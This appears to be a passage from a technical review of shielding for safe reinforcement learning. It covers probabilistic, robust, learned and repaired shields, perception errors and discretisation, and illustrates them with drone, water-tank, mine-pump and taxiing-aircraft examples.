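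A shield may need very little information, as the car example shows. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel area and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield took its inputs directly from the game's simulator, including the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers collected. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to measure these. The grid shields also had exact models of their environments. The experiments therefore show what shields can do under favourable conditions. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the learning curves vary by chance.

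### A second drone that tries to collide

In their November 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate pre-shielding on a grid with two drones. The agent controls the first drone, which has to deliver a package without hitting a building or the second drone. To compute the shield, they assume that the second drone tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves, as long as it moves only in ways the model allows.

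Könighofer and colleagues trained the agents with a masked version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, at its default settings. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The results were averaged over five runs of about 120,000 steps each. The shielded agent never had a collision and converged much faster than the unshielded agent, which learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward only after many collisions during training.

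Könighofer and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the shield handling the difficult part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone, so that the agent only has to learn the route. A shield will probably help less when the difficult part of a task has little to do with safety.

### When shielding helps learning and when it hurts

Shielding is more useful when rewards are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with three regions. Region A contains neither danger nor reward, and the agent can't leave it. Region B always leads to the goal. Region C carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that starts by choosing at random enters B in only a third of its attempts, and it may take a long time to learn to avoid C, because disasters there are rare. A shield that blocks both dangerous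 states and dead ends leaves only B, so every attempt produces useful experience. A shield that enforces only a safety property would still permit A.

The effect also depends on whether the reward encourages risky behaviour. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds for each method. The filter that simulated a safe fallback before permitting an action prevented every violation in both tasks. In the first task, the car earned more by driving fast along a circle close to the walls, and the filter sped up learning considerably and led to a higher final return. In the second, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and the filter sped up learning less because the shortest path was often safe.

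Shielding can slow learning. A restrictive shield may keep the agent from states it must visit to find the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues add that experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise. Replacing unsafe actions also skews which actions the agent tries. If the filter always substitutes the same emergency action, such as braking, the agent experiences that action far more often than the alternatives. If the filter picks the closest safe action, the agent spends too much time at the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues point out that random replacement spreads exploration evenly over the safe actions.

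In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, random replacement led to higher average rewards than action masking (another name for pre-shielding) or replacement with the closest safe action. This isn't strong evidence against pre-shielding, because the actions were continuous for most of the algorithms and the masking method could represent the safe actions only as a box with the same centre as the full range. Krasowski and colleagues report that masking is easy to implement and performs well when the agent has a finite list of actions.

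An agent trained without a filter may propose the same unsafe action again and again once a filter is added, so the system oscillates between the agent's choices and the filter's corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report that adding the filter only after training often degrades performance, and that agents do better if they learn to account for it during training. They tested this in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone.

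Removing a shield after training is riskier, but Carr and colleagues found that agents could remain safe in their experiments if the shield was phased out gradually. The agents learned to imitate the shield as its restrictions weakened. The shield must still stay on to guarantee safety, because safe behavior in tests doesn't guarantee safety on every possible trace. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield if it is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

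### Shielding as a software library

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a shield had to write much of the software connecting it to the learning program. Tempest, a synthesis tool from Könighofer's group, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to read into their own programs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning agents and their environments.

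A user takes three steps:

1. Supply an environment model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems and games, together with a safety property.
2. Let the library compute the risk of each action in each state. This happens once, before training. A threshold then separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and a threshold of zero permits only actions with no risk.
3. Put a pre-shield or post-shield wrapper around the environment and train as usual.

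The pre-shield wrapper gives the agent a list of yes-or-no values, one for each action, so it requires a learning algorithm that supports action masking. If no action meets the threshold, it permits those with the lowest risk. The post-shield wrapper works with any algorithm and lets the user choose whether to replace an unsafe action with a fixed action such as braking, the action of lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent ranks highest.

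The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the PRISM model. If this function uses only the current observation, the agent can work out all the information the shield uses, which satisfies the convergence condition about the shield's state. The observation must then contain any memory that the safety rule needs. For the ban on staying on a bomb, for example, it must include the number of consecutive steps the agent has already spent there.

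For the MiniGridSafe collection of grid environments, the library generates the PRISM model automatically, without a translation function. In one demonstration, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The opponent follows a fixed patrol route, but the shield is designed for an opponent that tries to catch the agent. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of catches kept rising throughout training.

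With the library, computing a shield and attaching it to a standard learning algorithm is routine. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user still has to build the environment model, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. The library also works only for small state spaces, because Tempest lists every state of the model individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace these lists with a symbolic representation.

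## What is the guarantee worth when the environment model is uncertain or wrong?

A shield computed from a safety game is guaranteed to prevent violations only if the environment behaves as modelled. If the wind blows in a direction that the designer left out of the model, for example, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Much recent work on shielding tries to weaken this condition, either by assigning probabilities to what the environment may do or by correcting the model from observations.

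### Where the condition enters the construction

In the product game of Alshiekh and colleagues, let Q and F be the states and safe states of the specification's automaton, and Q_M and F_M those of the environment model's. The safe states of the game are

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

The second part contains every state in which the environment has deviated from the model. The system counts as the winner in these states even if the specification has already been violated.

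The water tank game includes the assumption that the environment follows the model. Otherwise, the environment could win by emptying the tank in a single step, which the model excludes. The correctness proof shows that, with this assumption in the game, a run can violate the specification only if it also contradicts the model, at the same step or earlier.

All contradicted states belong to the winning region, so once the environment has contradicted the model, the shield treats every action as safe. Suppose the pressure in the inlet pipe rises and the tank goes from 60 to 63 litres in one second, although the model allows an inflow of at most 2 litres. The tank is not yet in danger, but from then on a shield built exactly as described would let the controller open the valve at 99 litres. The tank can also fill without warning, in the same second that the model first turns out to be wrong.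 At 97 litres the shield permits an open valve because, under the model, the level can reach only 99, but an inflow of 3 litres would fill the tank.

The designer can make the condition easier to satisfy by including more behaviour in the model, but the shield then interferes more. If the model allows an inflow of 3 litres per second, the highest level at which the controller may open the valve falls from 93 to 90 litres. Minimal interference is also relative to the model. For every action that the shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action has some probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The action may still be harmless in the real environment.

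### Fallback actions

The designer can at least decide in advance what happens outside the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the safest action available. A predefined action needs no model at run time, so it can still be used after observations contradict the model. Finding the safest action requires a model that ranks the actions, so this option suits cases where the model still describes the situation but no action in it is safe enough. Neither fallback restores the guarantee, and the designer has to judge without the game whether a fallback is suitable. Landing, for example, is a poor choice over water.

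Whether a shield can recover also depends on how it determines its current state. A shield that runs the two automata step by step never recovers once an observation contradicts the environment model. One that looks up each observation in a table can resume as soon as the drone is back in a winning cell, even if it got there by a movement that the model excludes, though the same movement may happen again.

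### Allowing a small risk

Sensors and actuators fail occasionally. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model without failures is too optimistic, while one in which sensors may fail at any time is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield instead uses a probabilistic model and permits actions whose risk is low.

Let R_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, R₀(s) = 0, and for h ≥ 1

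Q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · R_{h−1}(s′)

R_h(s) = the minimum of Q_h(s, a) over all actions a,

where the sum is over all next states s′. The shield permits action a in state s if Q_h(s, a) ≤ ε for a chosen threshold ε. The definition assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after a. Computing the table takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

The horizon has to be finite in many applications, because an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. Without a finite horizon, the shield would be nearly as conservative as one that allows no risk. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

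In one test of such shields, a drone had to deliver a package on a grid without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Drones with lower thresholds had fewer collisions during training.

Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, where the risk of a collision is relatively high. With a shield threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than either no shield or the strictest one. So allowing a little risk can help a lot, at least on a grid where the designers know the wind probabilities exactly.

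### Small risks add up

The threshold in this demonstration limits the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole flight. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that takes four steps. At each step, action A is harmless, while action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once.

A shield that judges each step afresh permits B. If the agent takes B now, it can still take A at every later step, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, which is within the limit. If the agent survives, the calculation at the next step is the same.

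| Number of times the agent takes B | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344 |

An agent that always takes B therefore has more than three times the permitted risk, although the shield allowed every step. Over twenty such steps with a limit of 0.05, the total risk would be about 0.64. Shields with absolute guarantees don't have this problem, because a system that stays in the winning region at each step stays in it for the whole run.

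If the agent has reached the second step and proposes B, the designer has three options:

- Permit B, because the agent can still behave safely from here.
- Permit B only if the agent didn't take it in the first step.
- Never permit B.

Könighofer and colleagues permit B and acknowledge that the agent may then exceed the limit. Making the decision depend on the first step keeps the total within the limit, but they consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and object that these shields block actions because of risks the agent has already survived. A complete ban works in this example, but in general it leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

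The objection about survived risks is irrelevant to an operator who wants at most one flight in ten to end in a crash. That operator needs a limit on the crash risk over the whole flight, so the shield has to record what the agent has done.

### What a shield with memory can guarantee

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines limits on the total risk of a run. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the limit and never change the behaviour of an agent that already respects it. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state process for which no shield can do both.

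The proof uses a process that first moves to one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that is certain to end badly. The total risk of a bad ending must not exceed 0.5, so an agent that takes the bad action on only one side is acceptable, while an agent that would take it on both sides has a risk of 1. The total risk depends on every path the process might take, but a shield observes only the path it does take. When an agent on the left proposes the bad action, the shield therefore can't determine what the same agent would have done on the right. If the shield permits the bad action on both sides, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable agent.

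A shield must therefore make an assumption about the other paths. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk along the current path,

Σ P_k · (Q(s_k, a_k) − V(s_k)),

where V(s) is the lowest achievable risk from state s, Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable risk after action a in s, and P_k is the probability of having reached step k on this path. When a proposal would raise the sum above the limit minus V(s₀), the shield permits only the safest actions. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. This is the option that depends on the first step, and it costs only a running total. In the left-right example, however, the optimistic shield permits the bad action on both sides, for a total risk of 1.

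The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It always stays within the limit but permits very little. On both the left and the right, it permits only the harmless action. In the four-step example, it permits B only in the last step, after three harmless steps have reduced the worst possible total to 0.1.

The shield that judges each step separately has neither advantage. After two Bs, the behavior it has allowed is no longer consistent with any agent that stays within the limit, which even the optimistic shield prevents. Heck and colleagues prove that the widely used δ-shields, which compare each action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state, can also fail in this way.

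Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between the two extremes. A saturated shield stays within the limit, but would exceed it if any further agent could pass unchanged. In the left-right example, a saturated shield might permit the bad action on the left and block it on the right. There are usually many saturated shields, and Heck and colleagues use a log of the agent's past choices to select one. They start with the classical shield, go through the log, and permit each choice if the worst-case total stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because an unimportant choice early on can use up the risk that a more useful one needs.

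The shield can also learn while the agent runs, but it must wait until an episode ends before permitting anything new. If it updated immediately, it would permit the bad action on whichever side the run went. Each updated shield would be safe, but the agent's total risk would again be 1.

The experiments compared the shields on small grids and on a power-management problem in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. These are some results for agents trained without regard to safety. Each cell gives the shielded agent's risk and the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

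| Problem and limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Smaller drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, about 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The δ-shield did nothing useful in the first two problems. In the third it was both safer and more permissive than the new shield, but the designer couldn't have known in advance that it would be. The shields built from a log usually came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. On the large grid, with 87,000 states, even the shield that updates itself during use answered about 900 queries per second.

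### Learning the probabilities from samples

All of Heck and colleagues' shields require the exact transition probabilities. If the true chance of a gust is 8% rather than the 5% in the model, the computed risks are wrong and the limit may not hold. The probabilities can be estimated from data, but estimates have errors, and if the estimated chance of a gust is too low, the shield is too permissive.

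*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval. The method samples every action in every state, counts where it leads, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability. It sets the confidence levels so that, with a probability of at least 95%, every interval contains its true value. When the algorithm computes the lowest achievable risk, it assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals.

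The number of samples matters a great deal. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the designer divides the 5% chance of error equally among them. If a particular crash has never occurred in n attempts, the upper end of its interval is 1 − 0.000025^(1/n):

| Samples without a crash | Highest crash probability in the interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 |

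After ten samples, almost every action may still be dangerous, so there may be no shield that satisfies the limit. The upper bound on a transition's probability also never reaches zero, so sampling alone can't show that the transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. With a known minimum, enough samples make it very unlikely that an existing transition has gone unnoticed.

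Their shield also handles accumulated risk differently, by storing a violation budget that starts at the limit for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and divides the budget among the states that might follow. The expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current one, and no state may get less than its own unavoidable risk. In the left-right example, the agent starts with 0.5 and can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right. In the four-step example, taking B immediately leaves a budget of 0 for all later steps. The method avoids the impossibility result because the agent specifies in advance where to take its risks, while the result concerns shields that receive only the agent's choice of action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits respects the limit and that,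 under some technical conditions, the agent loses almost no reward compared with the best safe policy for the interval model.

The tests covered two versions each of a media streaming problem, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state. When samples were few, a shield based on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold. The robust shields met the threshold wherever the group could construct them. They were overly cautious with few samples, but their rewards approached those of a shield with the exact model as the samples increased. Each satisfaction rate comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to verify the threshold precisely, so the case for safety depends on the proof.

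The samples came from a simulator in which the agent could try every action, including fatal ones, so the guarantee applies to the real system only if the simulator has the same safety-relevant probabilities. Those probabilities must also stay the same after sampling ends.

### Learning the machine itself

A designer with no simulator, data or list of possible states can try to infer the whole model during training. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn the model as a Mealy machine. Its inputs are the agent's actions and the environment's observable actions, and its outputs are observations such as "safe" or "too high".

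The learning algorithm is a variant of RPNI, a standard method for inferring automata from examples. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with one state for each sequence of inputs so far. It then merges states that are compatible, meaning that no recorded run shows them behaving differently. Merging lets the machine generalise. If two positions on a grid have merged and the agent has crashed by going north from one of them, the shield blocks that move from the other too. Waga and colleagues compute a pre-shield from the learned machine and the specification, and rebuild it regularly as training continues.

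With little data, almost any two states are compatible, so the original algorithm merges too many states and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the records contain a long enough sequence of inputs and outputs that starts from both. Actions that the agent has never tried lead to an extra state that counts as safe, because a shield that blocked everything unknown would leave the agent nothing to explore. Robust shields do the opposite and treat an unobserved transition as possible until the data make it unlikely.

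The shield therefore can't prevent the first crash of each kind. The safety proof by Waga and colleagues applies only once the learned machine covers every behaviour of the real system with the right outputs. They argue that training eventually reaches this point for the permitted actions, if the agent keeps trying all of them and the episodes are long enough to visit every state.

They compared the method with ordinary learning and with "safe padding", which also learns a model but doesn't merge states, on seven tasks with 30 runs each. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven. The reduction varied widely:

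- In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with ordinary learning and by about 70% compared with safe padding.
- On a grid with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell from 6,996 to 5,623, which is only a fifth.

The finished controllers were usually better as well. In a taxi task, 100% of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour, compared with 57% after ordinary learning. On the grid with two robots, the share was 73%, down from 80% after ordinary learning, probably because wrong merges had blocked useful exploration. Learning the machine lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

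The method assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent and the environment have both acted. Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their benchmarks to satisfy this condition. In a system with hidden randomness, the same inputs could produce different outputs, and no Mealy machine would fit the data. Even without hidden randomness, thousands of bad episodes are acceptable only where a crash does no harm, so the method is better suited to making training more efficient than to protecting real equipment.

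### Repairing the assumptions

A designer who knows a good deal about the environment may prefer to state this knowledge as formulas and revise them when they fail. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL made for specifications of the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees of the system.

Each side may contain initial conditions, rules about the current and next step, and liveness goals of the form GFp (p holds infinitely often). Synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the game, far less than synthesis for full LTL.

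Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water, to prevent flooding, and must be off after methane, to prevent an explosion:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump).

One assumption, G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane), is that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump would have to be both on and off in the next step, so no output is legal, and the original specification doesn't define what the shield should do.

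The group's system monitors the assumptions and starts a repair when one fails:

1. It pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool returns a strategy by which the environment could defeat the system. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the tool computes the shield from the result.

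In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is always realizable, that it fits the observed behaviour, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. The repair restores a guarantee, but a weaker one that allows the mine to flood while methane is present. That is probably the right priority, but the formulas alone don't establish that an explosion is worse than a flood. An advantage of the method is that a person can read the new formulas and object to them.

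Deep Q-network agents trained while the assumption held and were tested after it failed. An episode counted as a success if it satisfied the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Mean reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with a repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

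The fixed shield in the table had succeeded in every training episode. When no action was legal, it let the agent's proposed action through, which turned out to be a bad fallback. Switching the pump off instead would have satisfied the repaired rule with no need to learn formulas, so repair is most useful when the designer can't foresee which assumption will fail.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the model assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per time step under water. In the test, it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The shield based on the original model prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen in all training episodes but in none of the test episodes. The repaired shield succeeded in all test episodes, partly by giving up the requirement to reach divers at some depths. The agent's mean reward still fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test.

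Both tests took place in simulations, which can be paused while the repair runs. In a real mine, water would keep rising during the repair, which Georgescu and colleagues note can be slow for large specifications or frequent failures. A physical system would need a fallback action to use until the repair finishes. The repair also comes too late if the event that contradicts the assumption is itself the accident.

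Violations of some assumptions can't trigger a repair. To guarantee that high water is always eventually cleared, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Otherwise methane could keep the pump off forever. This is a liveness assumption, so no finite observation can contradict it. If the methane stays, the monitor never reports a failure, even though the pump stays off and the water keeps rising.

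## What if the true state is continuous, very large or only partly observed?

A shield reads symbols, such as "obstacle ahead" or "level 93", and enforces a property of sequences of those symbols. Whether the property also holds in the world depends on the labelling function, which turns raw measurements into symbols. This function was easy to trust in the earlier examples, such as the Seaquest shield, which read the oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A real vehicle, however, has to infer its state from camera images, moves through a continuous range of positions, and may share the space with many other vehicles.

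### A wrong label breaks no rule

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network classifies each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five bands of distance from the centre line with three headings. The controller then chooses left, right or straight on. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far to one side.

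Suppose the aircraft is in the rightmost band and already points to the right, so that only a left turn is safe. The network mislabels the image as "leftmost band, pointing left", a state in which only a right turn is safe, so the shield permits only a right turn. If the controller relies on the same label, it proposes a right turn, the shield passes it, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. If the controller has better information and proposes a left turn, the shield replaces it with a right turn and causes the accident.

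In both cases, the emitted trace pairs "leftmost band, pointing left" with "turn right", which is legal, so checking the log against the specification will reveal no violation. This can happen even if the transition model, which describes how the aircraft moves, is perfect. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point in their 2025 article. They write that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system labels a parked truck as a shadow, the car may hit the truck without entering a state marked "collision".

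### Shielding against a set of possible labels

One remedy is to model the vision system's errors and include them in the calculation. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantee is then meaningful only if the error model is accurate. It adds that classical error models often fit neural networks poorly, because a network's errors need not follow a simple pattern such as Gaussian noise.

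Scarbro and colleagues avoid modelling the errors. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the network report a set of states instead of a single one:

1. Collect images for which the true state is known and which the network did not see in training.
2. Check how much probability the network gave to the true state of each image, and choose a cut-off that a share of about 1 − α of the images reach.
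3. For a new image, report every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the collected ones, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield permits an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set. In the example, if the set contains both the true state and its mirror image, the shield permits no action. The aircraft could then take another picture, stop or alert a person, but Scarbro and colleagues leave this choice to the designer.

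They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft. They used 5,500 images, with 15% for setting the cut-off and another 15% for measuring the network's errors. A model checker then calculated the probability of failing or getting stuck for runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they analysed a shield that relied only on the network's best guess.

The sets generally reduced the probability of failure. With 1 − α = 0.95, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 0.99 and 0.995, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed its run less often. Failures fell at these levels partly because some runs ended early, and a stopped robot can't leave the taxiway.

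The 1 − α guarantee applies to each image separately, not to a whole run. If errors were independent, the chance that all 30 sets in a run contain the true state would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, at the lowest level of 1 − α and about 86% at the highest. A missed state doesn't always lead to a failure, but the method doesn't limit how often it does. The condition about the distribution is also hard to meet, because the group photographed the taxiway from random positions, while the images in operation come from wherever the shielded controller steers. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the procedure, but leave this, and any proof of safety for the complete system, to future work.

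The paper does prove a bound on the probability of failure for a shield that has perfect perception and never runs out of permitted actions, but small risks add up here too. With a risk limit of 0.1 per action, the strictest tested, the bound is 96% after 30 steps.

### Tracking every state that fits the observations

Correct labels may still leave the state uncertain, because sensors don't reach everywhere. For example, a robot is in a corridor with a trap in cell 6. It is equally likely to start in cell 1 or 2, and each move east is equally likely to take it one or two cells. After one move it may be in cell 2, 3 or 4, and cell 3 is the most likely. A filter that kept only this best guess would permit a second move, because a move from cell 3 ends in cell 4 or 5. But the robot may be in cell 4, so the second move has a one in eight chance of ending in the trap.

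To rule this out, the filter has to keep the set of all states consistent with what has happened, which researchers call the belief support. From a set B, after action a and observation z, the next set is

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and z is possible in s′}.

The filter permits an action only if every set that might result is winning, meaning the agent can stay safe from there whichever member is the true state. In the corridor, it therefore blocks the second move. If cell 2 had a mark on the floor and the robot saw it, the set would shrink to {2} and the filter would permit the move.

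This is the subset construction again, applied to the environment instead of the specification. The update needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible, not how probable they are. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that the winning region doesn't depend on the probabilities either. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.)

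Running such a filter takes little memory, since one bit per state is enough to store the current set. Computing the winning region is much harder, because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 10⁸¹ for n = 270. Most of these sets never occur, but deciding whether a winning policy exists is still EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The 2020 method therefore uses a SAT solver to look for a large winning region rather than the largest one. The resulting shield is safe, but it may block actions that a shield built from the largest region would permit.

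Carr and colleagues used this method for their shields, which the discussion of learning agents introduced. Their six tasks take place on small grids, and computing each shield took at most a few minutes. A rover with noisy readings of its position and battery gave a model with 270 states and a shield in 6 seconds. A task in which the agent has a short range of vision and must escape a faster robot gave 4,232 states. The following figures are averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, over 5,000 episodes with at most one violation each:

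| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Even phasing out the shield gradually left a few violations. Carr and colleagues also tried giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield. This helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices because the set describes the past, not the consequences of the next action.

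The shield doesn't lead the agent to its goal. In the escape task, an agent that chose at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one. But the shield can make gathering information worthwhile. In one run, it blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

As with any shield, the model must not leave out a real transition. Extra transitions do no harm if the rule is only to avoid bad states. If the agent must also be certain to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an invented one could be the only route to the goal. In both cases, the list of observations possible in each state must be correct, which makes the method hard to combine with a neural network that interprets camera images. If the list leaves out a mistake that the network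 can make, the true state may drop out of the set of possible states. But if the list allows for every conceivable mistake, every image is possible in every state, so the camera never narrows the set.

Larger problems need further restrictions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) computes winning regions in separate factors, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* uses sub-shields that limit how many states the set can contain.

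### Dividing a continuous space into cells

Positions, speeds and water levels vary continuously, but a safety game has finitely many states. The usual solution is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one game state. The game is a sound over-approximation of the real system if it meets two conditions:

- A cell counts as safe only if every point in it is safe.
- If an action can take some point in one cell to some point in another, the game contains that move, and the environment chooses among the possible moves.

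Every run of the real system then corresponds to a run of the game, so a strategy that wins the game also keeps the real system safe. But a safe strategy for the real system may still lose the game, because the game may contain runs that the real system can't follow.

In the water tank example, cells one litre wide give the limit found earlier, so the controller may open the valve at any level below 94 litres. With cells five litres wide, a level between 80 and 85 litres can reach almost 87 after one second, so the game must include a move to the next cell. Because the game tracks only the cell, it treats 86 litres the same as 89.9, and the level may move up another cell in the next second and again in the third. The level can rise by three cells in three seconds in the game, although the real rise is at most 6 litres, so the shield permits opening the valve only below 85 litres.

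Finding all the moves is easy for a tank, because the extreme levels in a cell lead to the extreme levels afterwards. It is much harder for non-linear systems and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) call the exact problem intractable and propose the "barbaric method", which systematically samples points from each cell, simulates what happens to them, and adds the resulting moves to the game. This approximation is not a sound over-approximation. If a point between the samples can reach a dangerous cell but none of the samples do, the game lacks that move and the shield may permit a fatal action. Finer sampling makes this less likely but needs more simulation. In their experiments, agents did better when the shield was present during learning than when it was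 added only afterwards, which agrees with the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One drone's position and velocity together have six dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells, and storing the winning region at one bit per cell would take 125 gigabytes. According to Könighofer and colleagues, state-of-the-art methods can handle environments with billions of states, so this grid is roughly a thousand times too large. At 30 cells per dimension, the grid has only 729 million cells, but each is more than three times as wide, so the shield blocks more safe actions. Adding a second drone would square the number of cells at either resolution.

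Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. This can make the model much smaller without weakening the guarantee. However, the model still has to include every dimension that affects safety, such as velocity for a fast drone.

### Filters for numerical signals

When a rule only compares numbers with each other or with fixed limits, the filter may not need a grid. It can treat each comparison as an on/off signal and use an ordinary shield. But the shield may then require a combination of signals that no numbers can satisfy.

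Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, give an example from engine control. The output μ is the relative error in the air-fuel ratio. In power mode, |μ| must stay below 0.2. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, it must stay below 0.02 until power mode returns. Let the Boolean signals B₁ and B₂ stand for |μ| < 0.2 and |μ| < 0.02. If the controller outputs μ = 0.3 just after the switch to normal mode, both signals are false. The rule requires B₂, so a shield that changes as few signals as possible makes B₂ true and leaves B₁ false, but no value of μ satisfies both |μ| < 0.02 and |μ| ≥ 0.2.

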